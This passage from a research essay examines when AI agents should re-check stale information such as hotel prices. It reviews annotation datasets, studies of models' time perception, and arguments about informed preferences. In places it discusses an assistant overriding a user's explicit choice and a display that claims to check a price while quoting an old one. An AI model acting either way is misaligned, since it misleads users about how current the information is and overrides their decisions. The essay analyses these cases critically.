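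It doesn't measure their combination very precisely either. If an annotator would answer directly after three minutes but call the tool after three hours, their threshold could be anywhere in that sixtyfold range. If c/L is 0.1, they could believe that the price changes as often as about every half hour or as rarely as every 28 hours. If c/L is 0.5, the range is about 4 minutes to 4.3 hours. A developer who wanted to know what people believe about hotel prices would learn much more by asking them.

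The annotators' beliefs came partly from the instructions, which told them to consider how fast the information changes and gave two examples: stock prices may need fetching again every few seconds or minutes, and a list of UN members perhaps once a year. The dataset includes scenarios about a stock order book and the list of UN members, with 20 conversations each. For those 40 conversations, the labels at least partly measure whether annotators had read the instructions.

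For everything else, the annotators relied on general knowledge. A survey of 20 conversations required 60 judgements and paid students about $2.60 and Credamo workers $4, or between 4 and 7 cents a judgement. At that rate, annotators were unlikely to research how hotels set their prices. The labels are quick impressions, which is also how most users would judge an assistant's behaviour.

Annotators did not face the consequences of their choices. Those who chose "call the tool" did not wait or pay for the result, and those who chose "answer directly" did not book a room at the wrong price. People who do not have to wait or pay for a lookup may ask for too many, which could be one reason "call the tool" was so common in the first version. Another possible reason is that two of the three gaps for the hotel are long enough to justify a lookup at c/L = 0.1, so the rule would also produce a similar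 majority for the tool.

In some scenarios the tool can also take actions, such as booking a room or reserving a parking space. In one type of conversation, the user makes a booking and later repeats the request as if they had forgotten it. The annotator must then decide whether the user wants a second booking. Annotators may prefer a direct answer because it avoids paying twice, regardless of whether the earlier information is stale.

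### No record of what changed

GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the tool results in the TicToc conversations, so the hotels in them are not real and nobody could check whether a price had changed between nine and noon. GPT-4o was prompted to write follow-ups for which a later tool call would return a different result. The dataset therefore assumes that the results change, and nobody measured how often such results differ after three hours.

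Other tests do have a record. Liu and colleagues describe a shop whose settings file grants free shipping on orders of 100 or more. An agent reads the file, someone lowers the limit to 50, and the agent says that an order of 60 does not qualify. Comparing that answer with the file shows that the agent's information was stale, without relying on anyone's opinion. The ledger in Singh and colleagues' simulated company serves the same purpose on a larger scale.

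*TIME* (2026) contains 77 short, timestamped dialogues. Some test whether a model's response after a time gap accounts for the possibility that earlier assumptions are out of date. A model can pass by treating the old information with suitable caution, even though the dialogue does not establish whether anything changed.

A record could be used to check the labels as a group, but not individually. Three hours after a lookup, the hotel's price has changed in about 118 cases out of 1,000. Under the trade-off assumed here, looking again is also the right decision in the other 882, because the assistant cannot know which case it is in. Similarly, an annotator who says "answer directly" three minutes after a lookup has judged well even if the hotel raised its price in the second minute.

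The same caution applies to tests that score outcomes. In the calendar experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents that repeated their earlier call succeeded every time if the service had not changed. Whether they should have read the documentation first depends on how often services change without notice, and the researchers set that frequency themselves. If a service changed once in a thousand uses, most people would label a fresh search of the documentation a waste of time, and they would be right for a routine calendar entry. Nobody has tested the accuracy of TicToc's labels by collecting many real lookups of each kind, recording how often the answer had changed after each time gap, and comparing those frequencies with people's choices.

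### What agreement between annotators shows

The annotators agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.857, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This is strong evidence that they understood the task in the same way and were not clicking at random.

Agreement among annotators is not evidence that they were right. If five annotators all believe that a hotel changes its price every 36 hours, when it really changes every 24, they will all choose to answer directly when the price is three hours old. The sample stays in the dataset because they agree, but if c/L is 0.1, the label is wrong. Adding annotators would not help if they shared the error, and the experiments on change rates suggest that many would.

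How much a shared error matters depends on the gap. For the hotel, with c/L = 0.1, the three samples differ enormously:

| Gap | Chance of a new price | Right decision | Error in the believed change rate that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.2% | Answer directly | Too high by a factor of 51 |
| 3 hours | 11.8% | Look again | Too low by a factor of 1.2 |
| 3 days | 95% | Look again | Too low by a factor of 28 |

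Almost nobody is wrong by a factor of 28 about how long hotel prices stay current, so the labels at three minutes and three days are very probably correct. This is the best defence of TicToc as a test. A model that quotes a three-day-old room rate has made a mistake by any reasonable standard, and a score under 65% on such samples indicates a real failing, regardless of how people formed their judgements.

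The margin is narrower for some slow facts. If a university changes its degree requirements once a year on average, the threshold is 38 days, and a gap of three months exceeds it by a factor of only 2.4. Annotators who thought that requirements last three years would all answer directly, and wrongly. (In reality the requirements probably change between academic years, so the date matters more than the length of the gap.)

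### What the filters removed

Cheng and colleagues were most likely to discard samples like the hotel's middle gap, where people's errors would show. Five annotators who all know the hotel's true change rate could still disagree there if some mind a lookup more than others. If their values of c/L are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, their thresholds are about 0.5, 1.2, 2.5, 3.9 and 5.4 hours. All five answer directly at three minutes and call the tool at three days. At three hours, the three with the lowest thresholds call the tool and the other two answer directly.

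These five people agree on the facts but have different preferences, and the split in their answers is the only sign of this. Discarding the sample is sensible if the aim is a clean test, since no answer would satisfy everyone. However, the remaining data then suggests that one threshold, somewhere between three minutes and three days, is right for everybody. An agent could match every remaining label and still check again too early or too late for most users.

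A second filter removed annotators whose answers were inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues expected each person's answers to stay the same or move towards using the tool as the time gap grew. They allowed one exception in a survey of 20 conversations, and rejected surveys with more than two without paying for them. The paper is unclear about surveys with exactly two. The filter is an easy way to catch people who answer at random, and its assumption holds for most facts, because the chance that something has changed since the last lookup can only grow over time.

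However, the chance that a direct answer is wrong can shrink again as more time passes. One of TicToc's scenarios is a laundry service, with typical gaps of three minutes, three hours and three days. Suppose the tool reports that a customer's shirts are in the wash and should be ready that afternoon. Three minutes later, they are certainly still in the wash. Three hours later, they may or may not be ready, so the assistant should check. Three days later, they are almost certainly ready, and the assistant could reasonably say so without checking.

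An annotator who reasoned like this would choose a direct answer, then the tool, then a direct answer again, and the filter would count the last step as a mistake. One such case would not have disqualified anyone, but if an annotator treated several deliveries, repairs and finished matches this way, the filter would have discarded their whole survey, including any good answers about hotels. The remaining labels are therefore biased towards the view that information only becomes less reliable with age, and an agent trained on them has little chance to learn that some questions can be answered without the tool once enough time has passed.

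## What language models already share with human time judgement

Before anyone trains an agent on staleness labels, it has already learned about time from text full of people complaining that a meeting dragged or reporting that a job took two weeks. It could pick up human errors from this text even if every staleness label were correct.

A model may describe human time judgement, for example by predicting that three hours will feel like two to a hotel guest. It may share the error and underestimate the elapsed time itself. It may also act on the error by answering from memory at noon instead of checking the price again. The user gets an outdated price only in the last case, and evidence that a model can describe the error does not show that it makes it.

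### Which story felt longer

Models describe human time judgement well. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, turned five illusions from the psychology of time into pairs of short stories. They generated 6,684 pairs from 115 templates and prepared another 250 by hand. The two events in each pair last equally long, and the question is which felt longer, either to the character or to the reader.

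Sixty people each judged 25 of the hand-prepared pairs on first instinct. The table gives an example of each illusion and shows where people's answers reliably matched the prediction.

| Illusion | Event that should feel longer to the character | Found for character | Found for reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional time dilation | Noticing a reflection during crucial work, not while casually reading email | Yes | No |
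| Oddball | Processing badges when something odd turns up midway, not when all are alike | Yes | Yes |
| Filled duration | An evening watching a ceiling fan, not one full of chores | Yes | No |
| Familiarity | Building a model aeroplane by unfamiliar steps, not familiar ones | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal order | Tying shoelaces in the wrong order, not the right one | No | Yes |

For filled duration, the prediction reverses for the reader, because a few busy seconds feel longer than a few empty ones. People showed the predicted effect in 7 of the 10 conditions. The study collected only about five judgements per pair from each perspective, so it may have been too small to detect the effect in the other three.

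Bao and Srikumar gave the same instructions to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wherever people showed an effect, the models showed it in the same direction, usually more strongly. On average, the models chose the predicted story 17 percentage points more often than people did (95% confidence interval 12 to 21). For example, people picked the empty evening as the longer one for the character in 70% of their answers, and the models did so in 84% of theirs.

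Most of the effects remained when the researchers removed words such as "unfamiliar", so the models were not simply reacting to those words. However, the preference for the empty evening fell towards chance. Psychological research or a named theory appeared unprompted in 39% of the reasoning from one model, Qwen3-32B. The model chose the predicted story about equally often with these references (81%) and without them (82%), so they don't explain why models exaggerate the illusions.

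This evidence supports the claim that models can describe human time judgement, but it doesn't show that they share it, because the models had no interval of their own to misjudge. The human participants had also only read about the events, so their answers may partly reflect beliefs about time.

Asking which event "felt longer" also fails to separate how long it felt at the time from how long it seems in retrospect. An empty evening drags while it lasts, but a busy one tends to seem longer afterwards. This matters for re-checking because people judge the age of a lookup in retrospect. A model that had learned only that busy time flies would predict that a user who had run six errands would underestimate the length of the morning more than one who had sat in a long meeting, when the reverse is probably true.

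### Models as stand-in annotators

Researchers often use models to simulate human participants because models cost less. Bao and Srikumar advise against substituting models' answers for people's in studies of how time feels. One explanation they suggest for the exaggeration is that a model gives the typical answer instead of answering like one person from a varied group. If 70% of people would choose one story, a model that always gives the majority answer would choose it every time.

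Using models as stand-ins for human annotators would hide real disagreement about staleness. Suppose 70% of people would re-check the hotel price after three hours. Five independent annotators would all agree on about 17% of such samples. If the stand-in models chose to re-check 87% of the time, an estimate based on the average gap in the story experiment, five independent answers would all agree on about 50%. A developer who kept only unanimous samples would keep about three times as many of these, and the labels would overstate how much people agree. Five answers from the same model would probably agree even more often, because they are not independent.

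The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. Gemma 3 27B chose the predicted story 96% of the time when it came first and 46% when it came second. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 79% and 83%. Anyone who uses models as annotators should therefore ask each question in both orders.

A more basic problem with using models to label staleness is that the models Cheng and colleagues tested scored below 65% on agreement with people about when to look again. Most of those models were older than the ones in the story experiment, but the two results suggest that a model can predict how time feels to people without predicting when they would want a lookup.

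### Years around a reference point

Some models also judge dates in a way that resembles human perception. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate, from 0 to 1, the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. This gave a million ratings per model. As a control, they repeated the task with the same figures described as numbers instead of years.

They then tested whether the ratings fitted a logarithmic scale centred on 2025. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of 2025, this scale gives

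distance = | ln|2025 − i| − ln|2025 − j| |

On this scale, 2015 and 2020 are 0.69 apart, while 1815 and 1820, also separated by five years, are only 0.024 apart. For years on opposite sides of 2025, the researchers added the logarithms of their distances from 2025 instead. The scale follows the Weber–Fechner law, a psychological rule that equal differences seem smaller between large quantities than between small ones. People's memory for the dates of television stories followed a similar pattern.

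The table shows how much of the variation in each model's ratings this scale explained, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column uses the logarithm of the year, with no reference point. Over these thousand years, that is close to counting the years between two dates.

| Model | Scale centred on 2025 | No reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
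| Llama, 8 billion | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern emerges as models grow. The two smallest Llama models lack it, but among the Qwen models the fit peaks at 14 billion parameters and is half as good at 72 billion. Including the reference point improves the fit by at most 0.09, so these ratings are modest evidence for it.

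Two other findings make it more convincing. The researchers looked for the years at which models rated neighbouring years as least similar, without assuming that this would be 2025, and found a fairly clear reference point between 2010 and 2024 in five models. They also found that a small share of artificial neurons, typically under 2%, responded much more strongly to a figure when it was labelled as a year than when it was labelled as a number. In the larger models, these neurons' average activity was lowest near a particular year and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it.

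The pattern probably comes from the training text. Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers representing its meaning, also place years in the distant past and future close together. A model could therefore learn the compressed scale from how people write about different years, without any sense of time passing.

This is some evidence that models share human time judgement, since the models gave their own ratings of the years instead of predicting what a person would feel. But Li and colleagues tested no people, so they could compare the models only with a general law. A compressed scale also doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions about re-checking, because it keeps dates in the right order.

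The reference point is a more practical concern, because it comes from training and does not advance while the model is in use. An agent that isn't told the date might mistake the period of its training text for the present and treat a two-year-old fact as current.

### How long their own work takes

Models' estimates of their own working time come closer to the judgement that re-checking requires, because there is a true duration to compare them with. These estimates are often far too long:

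| Source | Model | Typical forecast ÷ true time |
|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi | GPT-5 | 6.1 |
| Garikaparthi | GPT-4o | 3.6 |
| Garikaparthi | Qwen3-8B | 0.78 |
| Garikaparthi | OLMo3-7B | 0.55 |
| *your agents are not time aware* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| *your agents are not time aware* | Fable 5 | 3 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 |
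| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Fable 5.1 | 1.3 |

Garikaparthi used 68 tasks that took models between 1 and 90 seconds, such as writing a short program or a summary. The two OpenAI models overestimated these times by a factor of 4 to 7. The paper's headline result attributes this to models in general, but the two small open models typically guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant correlation with the true times.

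The models seem to have judged duration by how hard a task looked. In 11 pairs where the seemingly harder task finished first, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. Finishing the work did not improve their estimates much. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and in longer work with tools it estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

The August 2026 forum post *your agents are not time aware* tested coding agents on longer work. The overestimates were worst on short tasks and largely disappeared on tasks lasting several hours. Two months later, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published a revised set of 222 tasks, on which Sol's typical overestimate was about threefold instead of sevenfold. The revised set contains a smaller share of short exam questions, which may explain part of the improvement.

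People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy. The models make the opposite mistake, but they may have learned their idea of a normal duration from people. The essay *coding agents sense of time* calls this "anthropocentric time bias" and gives the example of a chatbot feature that Claude expected to take three to four weeks but took a day. Software plans and blog posts record how long work took people, and a model may repeat those figures for its own work.

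However, models do not simply copy human durations. In the forum post, Fable and Sol estimated that a human expert would need three to four times longer than they would. They expected to be no faster than people on short tasks, but about ten times faster on long ones. This fits the finding that short tasks produce the worst overestimates.

Some model forecasts also resemble human central tendency, in which people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. In an early experiment for the post, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict that rebuilding a program would take about an hour and a half, whichever program it was. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. But a model that knows nothing about how long tasks take will also guess too high for short ones and too low for long ones. In the later study, forecasts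 rose almost in proportion to the true times, so the resemblance had mostly disappeared.

Errors of this kind could affect re-checking by distorting an agent's estimate of *c*, the cost of a lookup. Suppose *c* consists only of waiting time, and an agent expects a lookup to take three times as long as it does. Its c/L rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and its threshold for re-checking the hotel price rises from 2.53 to 8.6 hours, so it answers from memory at noon even though it knows exactly how much time has passed. Nobody has shown that agents misjudge single lookups as badly as whole tasks, and they may judge lookups better, since tool logs often record how long a call took.

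### Time inferred from text length

The amount of text gives models one real source of information about duration. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* proposes that models treat tokens as units of time. The researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths, told them that the same system had produced both answers at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time from the text alone, and 93% to 100% of the time when they were also given token counts.

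When false timestamps made the longer answer look faster, the smaller models often relied on the text instead of the timestamps. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the timestamps only 27% of the time, and 13% when it also had the token counts. The reasoning model QwQ-32B followed them 99% of the time, with or without the token counts.

Agents may also use more than transcript length to estimate time. According to the forum post, their estimates of past running time still correlated with the true time at 0.4 after the researchers controlled for transcript length. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed explicit time cues, most of the large errors for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. On the remaining tasks, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable 5.1.

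These results support the view that language models are partly aware of time, but not that they sense it as people do. People have some sense of how long a morning has lasted even when they write nothing down, whereas a user's three-hour absence adds no tokens to the model's conversation.

### Acting on time

Models can adjust to time pressure, but they do so unevenly. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, six models gave answers that were 5% to 11% shorter on average when users wrote that they were in a hurry, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a game where longer reasoning used up the time left to find a bomb, some models wrote less as the countdown ran, while others barely changed.

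Agents do worse when they have to keep track of time themselves. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule, so they could have calculated the time left. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were given only the total time at the start, and in 97 of 300 when they were shown the remaining time at every turn. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes.

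The agents could evidently negotiate, and their offers were about equally good with and without the updates. But the updates may have helped by creating urgency as well as by giving the time left. In further tests by Sehgal and colleagues, vague warnings sometimes worked better than a countdown, and instructions to keep track of the time helped some models and hurt others.

An agent's ability to keep to a set time also differs from its ability to estimate time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, although its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. An agent's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it judges its remaining budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two, though training improved how agents responded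 when a task was likely to fail.

Fable 5.1 finished on time in only 4% of runs, and its errors looked very human. It usually ran too long on the shortest requests, at a median of 1.8 times the requested period, and stopped too early on the longest, at 0.3 times. This resembles Vierordt's law, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a simpler cause, which is that Fable mostly stopped when the task was done. When they asked it to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of how Fable perceives time.

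None of these studies shows that a human distortion of elapsed time affects a model's decision to check again. Researchers could test this with the hotel conversation by fixing the gap at three hours, showing the agent the timestamps and varying only whether the returning user mentions one long meeting or six errands. The price is equally likely to have changed in both cases, so more frequent re-checking after the errands would suggest that the agent was acting on a human sense of time it had learned from text.

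## Which parts of human judgement an agent should match

An agent may learn the human sense of time from ordinary text or from staleness labels. Either way, its developer has to decide which parts of human judgement it should act on. To do that, the developer has to separate factual errors from preferences, which is an old distinction in moral philosophy.

### Shown and informed preferences

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, defended a form of utilitarianism in which a person's good depends on their own preferences, not on pleasure or some outside standard. He called this principle preference autonomy. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them, and Harsanyi thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to satisfy unreasonable wants as reasonable ones.

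John Harsanyi distinguished people's "manifest" preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Later writers often call true preferences "informed preferences".

Someone who answers from memory at noon because three hours felt like two appears to prefer not looking, but they would look if they knew the time. An agent that looks again is therefore right by their own standards. The person with c/L = 0.15, who minds waiting more, would still choose not to look after learning the time.

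The definition can't be taken literally, because a person with all the relevant facts would already know the hotel's current price and would never want a lookup. For re-checking, "informed" has to mean knowing what the agent can find out before the lookup, such as how long ago the price was checked and how often it changes.

The definition covers reasoning as well as facts, which matters because facts alone may not be enough. Massey and Wu's participants could see the change rate on the screen but still gave it too little weight. An agent that gave people the facts and then copied their choices would copy that error, so an agent should also do the arithmetic.

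Even the drawbacks of a lookup are partly factual. Someone who thinks it takes a minute, when it takes three seconds, may decline it because of that mistake, though how much they mind waiting three seconds is up to them.

### Objections to informed preferences

Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone does not separate what people want from the mistakes they make, even if we favour the simplest explanation. The same choices could come from someone who pursues their preferences or from someone who acts against their own.

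A more ordinary version of this problem arises in the hotel example. Suppose a user tends to ask for a new price once the old one is 3.9 hours old. If their sense of time is accurate, their c/L is 0.15 and the agent should wait just as long. But if time feels to them only two-thirds as long as it really is, 3.9 hours feels like 2.6. Their c/L is then about 0.10, and the agent should check the price again after about two and a half hours.

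At noon, the agent loses little by confusing these two users. If it mistakes a real dislike of waiting for an error, it spends 15 cents on a lookup to avoid an expected loss of 11.8 cents, so it loses about three cents. If it mistakes an error for a dislike of waiting, it accepts an expected loss of 11.8 cents to save 10, so it loses about two. Both losses are small because the two options cost almost the same near the threshold. When more is at stake, the agent can ask the user.

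Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of human mistakes a developer must consider by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. The pull of time estimates towards the middle is an error that fits this assumption, since it is the best use of a noisy clock, so a developer can expect it and allow for it.

Correction can also become paternalism. Suppose the user writes at noon, "Just give me the total, don't look it up again." An agent might conclude that the user has lost track of time and look up the price anyway. Even if it were right about the time, it would have taken the decision away from the user. It should give the total and mention that the price is three hours old. If the user still doesn't want a lookup, the user and the agent no longer disagree about a fact, and the agent should accept the user's decision.

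Harsanyi's definition of what is good for people sets aside preferences they form under strong emotion. He wasn't giving anyone permission to overrule people, but his definition would be easy to abuse in this way. No instrument shows that a user is too impatient to choose well, so an agent that could decide this for itself could override almost anyone. It seems safer to limit correction to facts that a clock or a record can settle, such as whether three hours have passed, and to the arithmetic that follows from them.

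However, correcting human judgement without asking is not always paternalistic. A user who asks what two nights would cost leaves the method to the assistant, and is unlikely to feel overruled if it uses a clock to work out how old its information is.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that people form their preferences partly by using a system, so the system may be satisfying preferences it helped shape. If an assistant always answered instantly from memory, its users might come to find a three-second lookup intolerable. If the assistant then matched their impatience, it would be matching an effect of its own behaviour.

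Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target. Preferences come from people's reasons and values, depend on context, and change. They consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because these account for people learning new facts but not for changes in their values. They propose that an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on.

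Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare a model's responses usually judge them against a standard such as helpfulness, not by what they would want for themselves. The TicToc annotators were not booking a room themselves, so on this view their staleness labels are evidence of what a good assistant would do. The labels are poor evidence of this wherever an annotator misjudged how quickly the information changes.

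For elapsed time and change rate, it hardly matters which view is right, because no plausible standard for a good assistant includes losing track of time. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI with people's combined preferences, similarly argues that people who reflect on the AI they want would choose an accurate one over a flattering one. The views differ on how much an error matters. A user who is passing on a price for someone else to pay may truly not care whether it is right, but a good assistant would care.

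The objection is also weaker for a hotel price than for, say, career advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can represent preferences in narrow settings such as travel planning, because people planning a trip usually know how they would trade off time, comfort and money.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue for starting from explicit principles rather than observed behaviour. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at following them, and that many of the biases in observed behaviour do not shrink as the dataset grows. For example, most people would agree with the re-check rule, which says to look again when the expected loss from a stale answer exceeds the burden of a lookup, but many of them would break it in practice. However, no principle can supply the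 rule's values for *c* and *L*, so the developer still has to learn them from people.

### What users know better than the agent

A user's stakes and patience can matter much more than their errors in judging time. The threshold for the hotel is 14 minutes with c/L = 0.01 and 16.6 hours with c/L = 0.5. An assistant that knew the elapsed time and the change rate exactly, but assumed c/L = 0.1 for everyone, would wait ten times too long before checking for the first user and less than a sixth as long as it should for the second. By comparison, a user who perceives three hours as two is off by a factor of only 1.5.

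*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and fixed. Preferences about stale information differ between users and change over time. The same user may want only a rough budget at 9:00 and be about to pay at noon, so the assistant should judge the stakes from the latest message where it can.

Users may also know facts that the agent lacks. If the receptionist has promised to hold the rate until six, the price will not change before then, however often it has changed in the past. If the user saw the price change four times yesterday because of a conference, the average time between changes may have fallen to six hours and the threshold to 38 minutes. In both cases the user might seem to be misjudging the change rate, but an agent that corrected them would introduce an error.

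An agent should therefore treat a person's disagreement as possible evidence and ask for the reason if it matters. It should give a lot of weight to a particular fact, such as the receptionist's promise. Once it has a record of this hotel's prices, it should give little weight to a general impression that hotels don't change their prices much, because people respond too weakly to differences in how often things change.

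The agent should also interpret language as people do. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), studies suggest that people talk to language models with much the same expectations they have of other people. A user who writes at noon about "the price you gave me just now" probably means the 9:00 price, because it was the last thing the user and the agent discussed. An agent that took "just now" to mean the past minute would find no such price.

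A model of human time errors can also help the agent understand the user. Suppose the assistant looked up the price at 9:00 and again at 10:15, and at noon the user asks about "the price from two hours ago". The 10:15 lookup is closer by the clock, but on the line that Balcı and colleagues fitted to their Turkish data, the 9:00 lookup would feel 127 minutes old and the 10:15 lookup only 76, so the user more likely means the 9:00 price. Individual estimates vary too widely for the agent to be sure, so it should give the time of the lookup in its answer. It would still use the clock to decide whether that price is too old.

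### Agents that people can predict

People also need to know what to expect from an agent, which could be a reason to make it behave as a person would. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate system can be worse for its users if it breaks their expectations. In the experiment, online workers sorted objects into defective and sound with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer another way for no gain or loss.

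Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so workers who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. But its mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on all blue squares, and a worker who learned the pattern could earn 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better with the update unless it added new kinds of mistake, in which case they did worse than with the old Marvin, although their results steadied once they had learned the new pattern.

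The direction of a correction therefore matters. Suppose an assistant has always looked up the hotel price before answering, and its developer now lets it reuse a price for 2.53 hours. The benefit outweighs the harm, but the assistant will sometimes give an outdated price where it never did before, and users who have learned to trust every price have no reason to doubt it. An assistant that used to reuse prices all day and now looks them up again after 2.53 hours makes no new mistakes of this kind, though its users wait a little more often. A developer should announce the first change but probably doesn't need to announce the second.

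Newer studies confirm that expectations matter. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judged a model's chances on some questions after seeing it succeed or fail on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions they got wrong. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users found that their usual ways of writing prompts worked less well. The paper recommends that systems adapt to users' habits after a major update. For re-checking, this would mean that a user who habitually types "check again" still gets a lookup, even if the new agent would otherwise have reused the price.

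But an agent does not have to resemble a person to be predictable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. The average was 23 cents when the tool failed on easy diagrams, as a person would not, and 25 cents when it failed on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

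The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones. They now suggest that people need a clear idea of what a tool can do, and that the tool need not be humanlike, since everybody relies on calculators. This was only one experiment with a simple pattern of errors, and participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after failures on easy tasks. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that an agent must share people's mistakes for them to rely on it.

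Copying felt time would also make an agent harder to predict, because felt time varies so much from person to person and from one morning to the next. A rule based on the clock is easier to learn, especially if it uses a round number. Suppose the assistant always looked up hotel prices again after two hours instead of 2.53. Whenever a question came in that extra half hour, it would spend 10 cents to avoid an expected loss of between 8 and 10 cents. The round number would therefore cost at most 2 cents per question in that period, which is worth spending on a rule that users can remember.

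Developers who want to know whether users can predict an agent should test users' predictions instead of asking how predictable the agent feels. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt but did not make people's predictions more accurate. When the program was made more random, people predicted it less accurately, though it felt just as predictable as before. A developer could show users a conversation up to the noon question and ask them whether the assistant will look up the price again.

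### How long a lookup feels

An agent should correct a person's sense of how long ago it looked up a price, but not their sense of how long they are waiting for a new one. The age of the price is a fact, so the person can be wrong about it. The burden of a wait is largely how it feels. If ten seconds feel endless, the wait was unpleasant, and telling the user how short it was would not comfort them.

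What people see while they wait can change this burden considerably. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 118 people search for the same flights on two simulated travel sites that returned identical results. One site answered instantly. The other took 30 or 60 seconds, showing either a plain progress bar or one with a running list of the sites it was searching. The table shows how many people preferred the slower site.

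| Wait | Progress bar only | Progress bar and visible search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 42% | 62% |
| 60 seconds | 23% | 63% |

In a further experiment, people who watched the search thought the site had made more effort, felt more grateful and valued the service more. Seeing the site work mattered more than how much work it appeared to do. People noticed when it showed a search of 36 airline sites instead of three, but they did not rate the service significantly higher.

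The effect has limits. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service lower (2.5 out of 7) than those who got the same match instantly (3.2). The benefit also faded after about 30 seconds of waiting for flights and 15 for dates. Someone who is happy to watch one flight search might not want to watch a lookup for every follow-up question.

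An agent can reduce *c* by presenting a lookup well. If *c* consists only of waiting and showing the search halves it, c/L for the hotel falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the threshold falls from 2.53 to 1.23 hours. The assistant can then look more often without annoying users more.

The obvious objection is that this is deception. Buell and Norton write that the mere appearance of effort is enough, and their travel site showed its list of airlines without searching any of them. A company could likewise add delays and invented steps to make its product seem diligent. Harsanyi's distinction would divide users into two groups. Some might still choose the slower site if they knew that the extra half minute achieved nothing, just as diners enjoy an open kitchen. Others would feel cheated, because their preference depended on a false belief. The experiments did not separate the two groups.

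Showing a real lookup while it runs is not deceptive. Buell and Norton mention that the US Postal Service has tried screens that let customers follow each step of a transaction. For information that can go stale, though, a false display would be worse than ordinary showmanship. An assistant that displayed "checking the current rate" and then quoted the 9:00 price would mislead the user about how current the price is, which is what they need to know. This could happen without any intent to deceive. In the test reported in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, OpenAI's search service fetched the new version of a page and still answered from the old one, so even an honest display of the fetch would have misled users.

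### Where matching copies an error

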